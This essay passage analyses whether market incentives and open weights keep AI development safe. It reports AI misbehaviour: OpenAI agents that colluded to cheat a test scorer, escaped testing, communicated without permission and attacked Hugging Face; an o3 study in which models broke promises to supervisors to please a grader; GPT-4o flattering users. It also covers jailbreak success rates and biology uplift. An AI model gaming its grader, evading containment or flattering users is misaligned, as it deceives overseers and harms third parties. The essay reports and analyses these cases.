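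He does not rely on equal access for security either. He writes that society must ensure that defenders "always have a greater balance of power and resources", and he proposes that labs give the US government unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems early. This sensible proposal would provide the head start needed to close the window in the example above. But it keeps people safe by giving defenders better access than everyone else, at least for a time, which is the opposite of the approach in the lawyer example.

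Access to a model also doesn't give users control over the company that made it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever Meta decides, which protects them if the company changes its terms, but someone who uses Meta's hosted agent lacks this protection. In both cases, Meta decides what goes into the next model and whether to publish it. Zuckerberg acknowledges part of this problem, writing that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. He says Meta's independent directors will have the power to approve safety criteria and review whether each release meets them.

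The essay supports the corner-cutting argument in one respect. Zuckerberg writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that doesn't devote a large amount of computing power to self-improvement "will inherently fall behind". He suggests that such a system could get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity, and so become more powerful than everyone else combined. It would need only about 1% of the world's computing power to do this, because 1% used 100 times as efficiently would exceed the other 99%.

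Zuckerberg's answer is that Meta and like-minded companies should build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting a "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. By his own figure, a majority might not be enough. If 10% of the world's computing power went to self-improving systems with a hundredfold advantage, they would have about 11 times the effective power of the other 90%, unless people's own agents got the same improvements. He also suggests that several self-improving systems might check one another, but concedes that nobody can count on such systems to be benevolent. He thinks the labs should "coordinate and adjust" if one shows signs of harmful behaviour.

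Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, doubts that Meta could control such a system at all. He pointed out to Fortune (2026) that AI models, including Meta's own, had already hacked other companies at least three times.

### How much risk open weights add

What an open release adds depends on what people can already get. Closed models have safeguards, but these often fail. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. This supports LeCun, because safeguards that fail so often protect people less. The panel also found that open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so any dangerous abilities closed models acquire may soon be available without safeguards.

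OpenAI tested its open model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained it to be as capable as possible at creating biological threats and at hacking. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. This is good evidence about one release, but the comparison with other open models gets easier to pass whenever someone publishes a stronger one.

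The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

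AI may still have helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group got further through almost every stage the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

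The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The tested models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial is a reasonable stand-in for a test of an equally capable open model with its safeguards removed. It did not compare open models with closed ones.

AI helped beginners much more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners using mid-2025 models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as those with only the internet. The beginners using models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The two studies' results are consistent if handling cells and equipment is the harder part for a beginner. That would be less of an obstacle for trained biologists, but neither study tested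 how much AI helps them.

A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), suggested repeating such trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if the results got worse. He added that this works only when a developer can reverse a release. Developers cannot recall open weights, so a trial that finds a danger six months after release comes too late for that model.

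The evidence on loss of control is more favourable to open models. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Perhaps nobody has looked hard enough, but critics of open weights have a much better case on misuse.

### Meta's releases and its interests

Meta has not followed its own argument consistently. It published the weights of its Llama models, though its licence restricted some uses, and in 2024 it claimed that the largest was the first open model to reach the frontier. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence, as Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to*, reported. He expected Meta "to continue to not open source everything that we do", according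 to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*

Meta then kept its larger Muse Spark model closed. Alongside the August 2026 essay, it opened the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had trained Glimmer on the outputs of the closed Muse Spark, a method called distillation. Holding back the strongest model is a reasonable precaution if open release is risky, but in the essay Zuckerberg calls labs that train powerful models and keep them for themselves "the most dangerous scenario". Meta isn't quite doing that, because it lets people use its closed models. But they cannot inspect or alter those models, and his 2024 argument requires that they can.

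Openness also suits Meta's business. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can give away a model that OpenAI or Anthropic would have to sell. Free models put pressure on those rivals' prices, and if the industry builds on Meta's designs, Meta is less likely to depend on another company's platform. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that his frustration with Apple's control of the iPhone had shaped his thinking. He also suggested that closed labs warn about open models because they make their money by selling access. That suspicion is as fair as the suspicion that Meta supports openness because it helps Meta's business. Competition from cheaper models could also leave a closed lab with less money and less time for testing, so open weights may spread power and still add to the pressure that Amodei describes.

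The wider industry took Meta's side in July 2026, after the Chinese open model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and many others signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Many signatories stood to gain. For example, Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft rents out the computers. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate.

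The signatories repeat the arguments about scrutiny and defence, and add that closed models create "single points of failure" that attackers can breach. They also admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Yet they want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms", and Zuckerberg likewise proposes to adjust his strategy on biological risks if harmful examples emerge. The developer of a closed model can wait for such evidence and then restrict access, but the developer of an open model can adjust only the next release, because people will already have copies of the one that caused the harm.

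## Do customers, liability and reputation reward safe AI?

In a post on X on 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace and can do so without waiting for the others, ABC News reported. The balance-of-power argument is about what happens once many people have powerful AI, while this one is about why labs would build it safely to begin with. It applies to closed models as much as to open ones.

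Beyond the incentives from customers and liability, Zuckerberg (2026) predicted that trust and alignment would soon distinguish models more than anything else, so any lab that doesn't focus on alignment "will fall behind". The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reported the same prediction in *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026). As evidence, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed Muse, its AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security, which he called "clearly the right thing for people and for us", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Later that month, Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported his view that demand pushes companies towards safety.

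Zuckerberg mostly uses "aligned" to mean that an agent does what its user wants. Customers have good reason to pay for that. But an agent that does what its user wants can still harm other people, either because the user is a thief or because the agent carries out an honest request in a harmful way. His claim about customers therefore covers only part of what people fear from AI, and he needs the claim about liability to cover the rest.

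### What customers, courts and reputation need

Customers reward safety when a fault hurts them and they can detect the fault, either before they buy or soon enough afterwards to switch. A customer whose AI agent books the wrong flight will notice within the hour, but one whose agent writes a program with a hidden security flaw may not notice for years, and may never connect a resulting break-in with the agent.

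Courts can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but only if someone traces the harm to the developer and proves it. If victims can trace half of cases and courts award them half of their losses, the developer expects to pay $25 for every $100 of damage its model does. A company also can't pay more than it is worth, so liability is weakest for the disasters that worry people most. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage would pay at most a tenth of the damage.

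Reputation encourages safety only if buyers hear of a company's failures, hold them against it later, and have a better company to turn to. It can discourage harm to people who aren't customers, because buyers sometimes avoid a firm for what it did to others. But it restrains only a company that expects to need customers for years. Zuckerberg wrote in August that labs which neglect self-improving AI will fall behind. A lab that hopes to win that contest soon has less reason to care what buyers will think of it later.

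### Hospitals and garages

Economists have studied how competition affects safety in older industries, and the results point both ways.

From 2006, English patients who needed planned treatment could choose among several hospitals, and the National Health Service paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) compared deaths within 30 days of a heart attack in areas where hospitals had many rivals and areas where they had few, before and after the reform. Once the reform began, the death rate fell faster in more competitive areas, by about an extra 0.3 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of additional competition (roughly the gap between an average area and a fairly competitive one).

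Critics objected that people having a heart attack don't choose a hospital, because an ambulance takes them to one. Cooper and colleagues used heart attack deaths as a sign of a hospital's general quality, reasoning that a hospital which improves to attract patients with a choice will also treat its emergencies better. If they are right, the finding is more useful to Zuckerberg than it first appears, because competition for people who can choose may also protect people who can't, as long as the same staff and habits serve both.

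*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found the opposite in New York State, where drivers must have their cars' exhaust tested but can choose which private garage does it. The study covered 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The researchers concluded that competition pushed inspectors towards illegal leniency. Their evidence is a correlation, since nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, but the lost customers show that honest inspectors risked losing business.

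Regulation limited prices in both markets, so hospitals and garages had to compete on what their customers valued. Patients value staying alive, while drivers want to pass the test, and other people breathe most of the pollution from a car that should have failed. The difference in results is therefore well explained by who bears the harm, though two studies of such different trades can't rule out other explanations, such as doctors' professional standards.

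It isn't the whole explanation either. In the 1990s English hospitals competed under an earlier scheme, in which local health authorities and some family doctors bought care for patients and could negotiate over price. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that where competition was stronger, waiting times were shorter but heart attack deaths were higher. The patients bore the harm then too. But the buyers could see waiting times and prices and had no published death rates, so the hospitals appear to have improved the measures buyers could see at the expense of patients' survival.

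Zuckerberg also wrote in his post that it is good practice for labs to engage independent evaluators, and he hoped for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem" of them. A lab that chooses and pays its own evaluator is in much the same position as a New York driver choosing a garage in the garage study. If evaluators compete for the labs' business, a strict one may lose clients to a lenient one, and adding more evaluators could make this worse. To avoid the problem, labs would need to give up the choice of evaluator or the power to withhold payment.

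### What users approve of

Customer power over AI had a small test in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered users to a degree that many found absurd. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

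The users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' approval and released the update anyway. Users complained loudly, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The company later said that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

Zuckerberg could fairly claim the withdrawal as a success, because no regulator or court would have acted within three days. But the same customers had helped cause the fault by rewarding individual answers that pleased them, and they objected only when they saw the pattern. They saw it quickly because the flattery was crude. A model that flattered people a little less might have kept its high ratings and stayed on sale.

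A later experiment suggests how a fault of this kind could escape notice. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model tries many answers and a program called a grader scores them. The model may learn to pursue high scores for their own sake. Such a model is hard to catch because, whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, it behaves exactly like a model that shares the developer's aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty. The other's described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking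 a promise to a supervisor.

They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run, which included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader would reward finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader would reward honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought would score well. In coding tasks, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers, though the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others.

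Nobody sold these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard methods would be enough, because a model that seeks approval can pass the tests meant to expose it. This is a problem for an argument that relies on customers, because customers judge a model's answers as graders do. A model that has learned to satisfy graders will satisfy customers too, for as long as they are looking. Competition would then favour models that are good at winning approval, whether or not they are aligned when nobody checks.

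### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they did between 7 and 13 July. Summarising its findings, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation helped one another to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The reason they gave most often in their reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people. This resembles the approval-seeking in the o3 experiment, but on a much larger scale and with a real victim. The investigation did not establish that the same kind of training caused it.

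Customers had little to react to, since someone who used ChatGPT that week could not have told from its answers that anything was wrong. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or how its products worked, while Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five of its own customers' datasets.

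On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but leaves them out or removes them in its experiments. A lab can have a good reason to do that, because safeguards suppress the dangerous abilities it needs to measure, but the test environment must then prevent the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If the allegation is true, OpenAI protected the product its customers use but was careless with experiments they never see, so the benefit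 that English emergency patients may have got from competition did not extend to Hugging Face.

OpenAI disputes that it is reckless. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge every major lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This may have some force as a defence, but if every lab has the same fault, a customer who is troubled by it has nowhere better to go, and reputation can't reward safety. Amodei made this slightly harder still when he said, on the day of Zuckerberg's post, that labs should examine their own records after a rival's accident and resist calling the rival unsafe. That is gracious and probably good for cooperation between labs, but in most industries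 rivals are among the main people who tell buyers about a product's faults.

The lawsuit is a better test of liability, though it is still undecided. The harm was unusually easy to trace because the victim was a technology company that noticed the intrusion and told OpenAI. What OpenAI will pay is much less clear. Xinhua reports that California is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every proven violation of its unfair competition law. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court found that each defendant committed one violation on 80 of those occasions, the penalties would total $400,000, too little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted a misleading promise to each of a million users as a violation, a single defendant would owe $2.5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits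 from the practices and to change them, and those orders could cost more than the penalties.

Anyone who relies on liability, as Zuckerberg does, should welcome a suit like this. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control, and admitted to the larger number after the state began investigating. The complaint also uses what the company had published about its own failures. But a lab that expects its reports to be used against it in court has a reason to write fewer of them, and customers, who depend on such reports to judge a lab, would then know less. Penalties for concealment could offset this if they were heavier than the penalties for the accidents.

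LeCun sees no cause for alarm in the recent incidents. He told Fortune that they were "totally preventable", because the agents were doing what people had asked of them in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity (Constantin 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). In the complaint, the attorney general agrees with much of this and also rejects the idea of "rogue" systems run amok.

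But if LeCun is right that the incident was easy to prevent, competition should already have led OpenAI to prevent it, since the company had strong rivals and a famous name to protect. His diagnosis makes the technology look less frightening, but it also suggests that competition and reputation did not give OpenAI enough incentive to make an easy fix.

LeCun could reply that he never promised markets would prevent every accident. He argues that the danger is small and that engineers will deal with it, so the incident is more of a problem for Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg could reply that competition mostly improves safety after a failure. Airlines and carmakers became safer by learning from accidents, and OpenAI has now tightened its test environments while customers, rivals and a court watch. The incident also doesn't show what a lab without rivals would have done. Such a lab might have built equally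 leaky environments and taken longer to fix them.

Some evidence supports a version of this reply. According to the complaint, the agents also gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. Even a company that cared little about strangers wouldn't want that, so OpenAI probably wasn't calculating that others would bear the harm. It seems to have misjudged what its agents could do. If so, the threat of a larger fine might not have prevented this, because a company can't respond to a risk it hasn't noticed.

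But haste makes such mistakes more likely, and so does habitually putting staff and attention into the next model before securing the last one. OpenAI also had time to learn. Greenblatt notes that, by the company's own account, its agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, two months before the attack. Learning from accidents works when someone catches the small ones, but here they went uncorrected until a break-in at another company led to repairs.

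### Delays that no rule required

Some companies have held back without waiting for an accident or a rule. Meta did so with Muse. Anthropic has put off training its next model. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as Amodei announced in his November essay.

These decisions refute the crudest form of the corner-cutting argument, that competition leaves a lab no choice. They are weaker evidence that the market rewards restraint. For that, Meta would have to show that Muse gained more from customers' trust than it lost by arriving late, and Zuckerberg's post gives no such figures. A company can also pay for safety because it believes in it, or because profits from another business allow it to. Meta has advertising income that most AI developers lack, so its ability to wait is little evidence that they could. Amodei thought that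 holding back the first version of Claude had hurt Anthropic commercially.

In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Kobe Yank-Jacobs (2026) argues that Meta now adds to the pressure on other labs. He thinks Anthropic's race to the top may fail if a strong rival gains ground by putting speed and scale first. Meta's attitude to safety hardly mattered to the other labs while its models lagged, but Muse Wonder, released in October 2026, was among the most capable models available. He adds that Zuckerberg wrote the safety statement that the heads of the labs signed at the White House in September. Yank-Jacobs calls the statement toothless, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

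Much of Yank-Jacobs's case rests on Zuckerberg's past. He says that Facebook increased political extremism, that Instagram addicted teenagers, and that Zuckerberg promised in 2018 to clean up abuse on Facebook but argued a year later that platforms should police less. This history proves little about Meta's record on AI, but it does weaken the argument that reputation rewards safe AI. If buyers held a company's past against it, Meta would have entered the market for personal assistants at a serious disadvantage. Yet Yank-Jacobs describes Muse as one of the first popular personal assistants. People may have judged Muse on its merits, forgotten Meta's history, or never cared about it.

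Muse's success also helps Zuckerberg's case because the product arrived months late and became popular anyway, which suggests that falling behind is not always ruinous. The delay may have done little harm because no competitor had yet won the market for personal assistants, whereas two labs competing closely to build the strongest model could each lose far more by waiting. Sam Altman, who runs one of those labs, said on the day of Zuckerberg's post that safety and monitoring should come before new abilities. But he conceded, as 澎湃新闻 reported, that people had reason to fear that competition would keep AI companies from putting safety and monitoring first.
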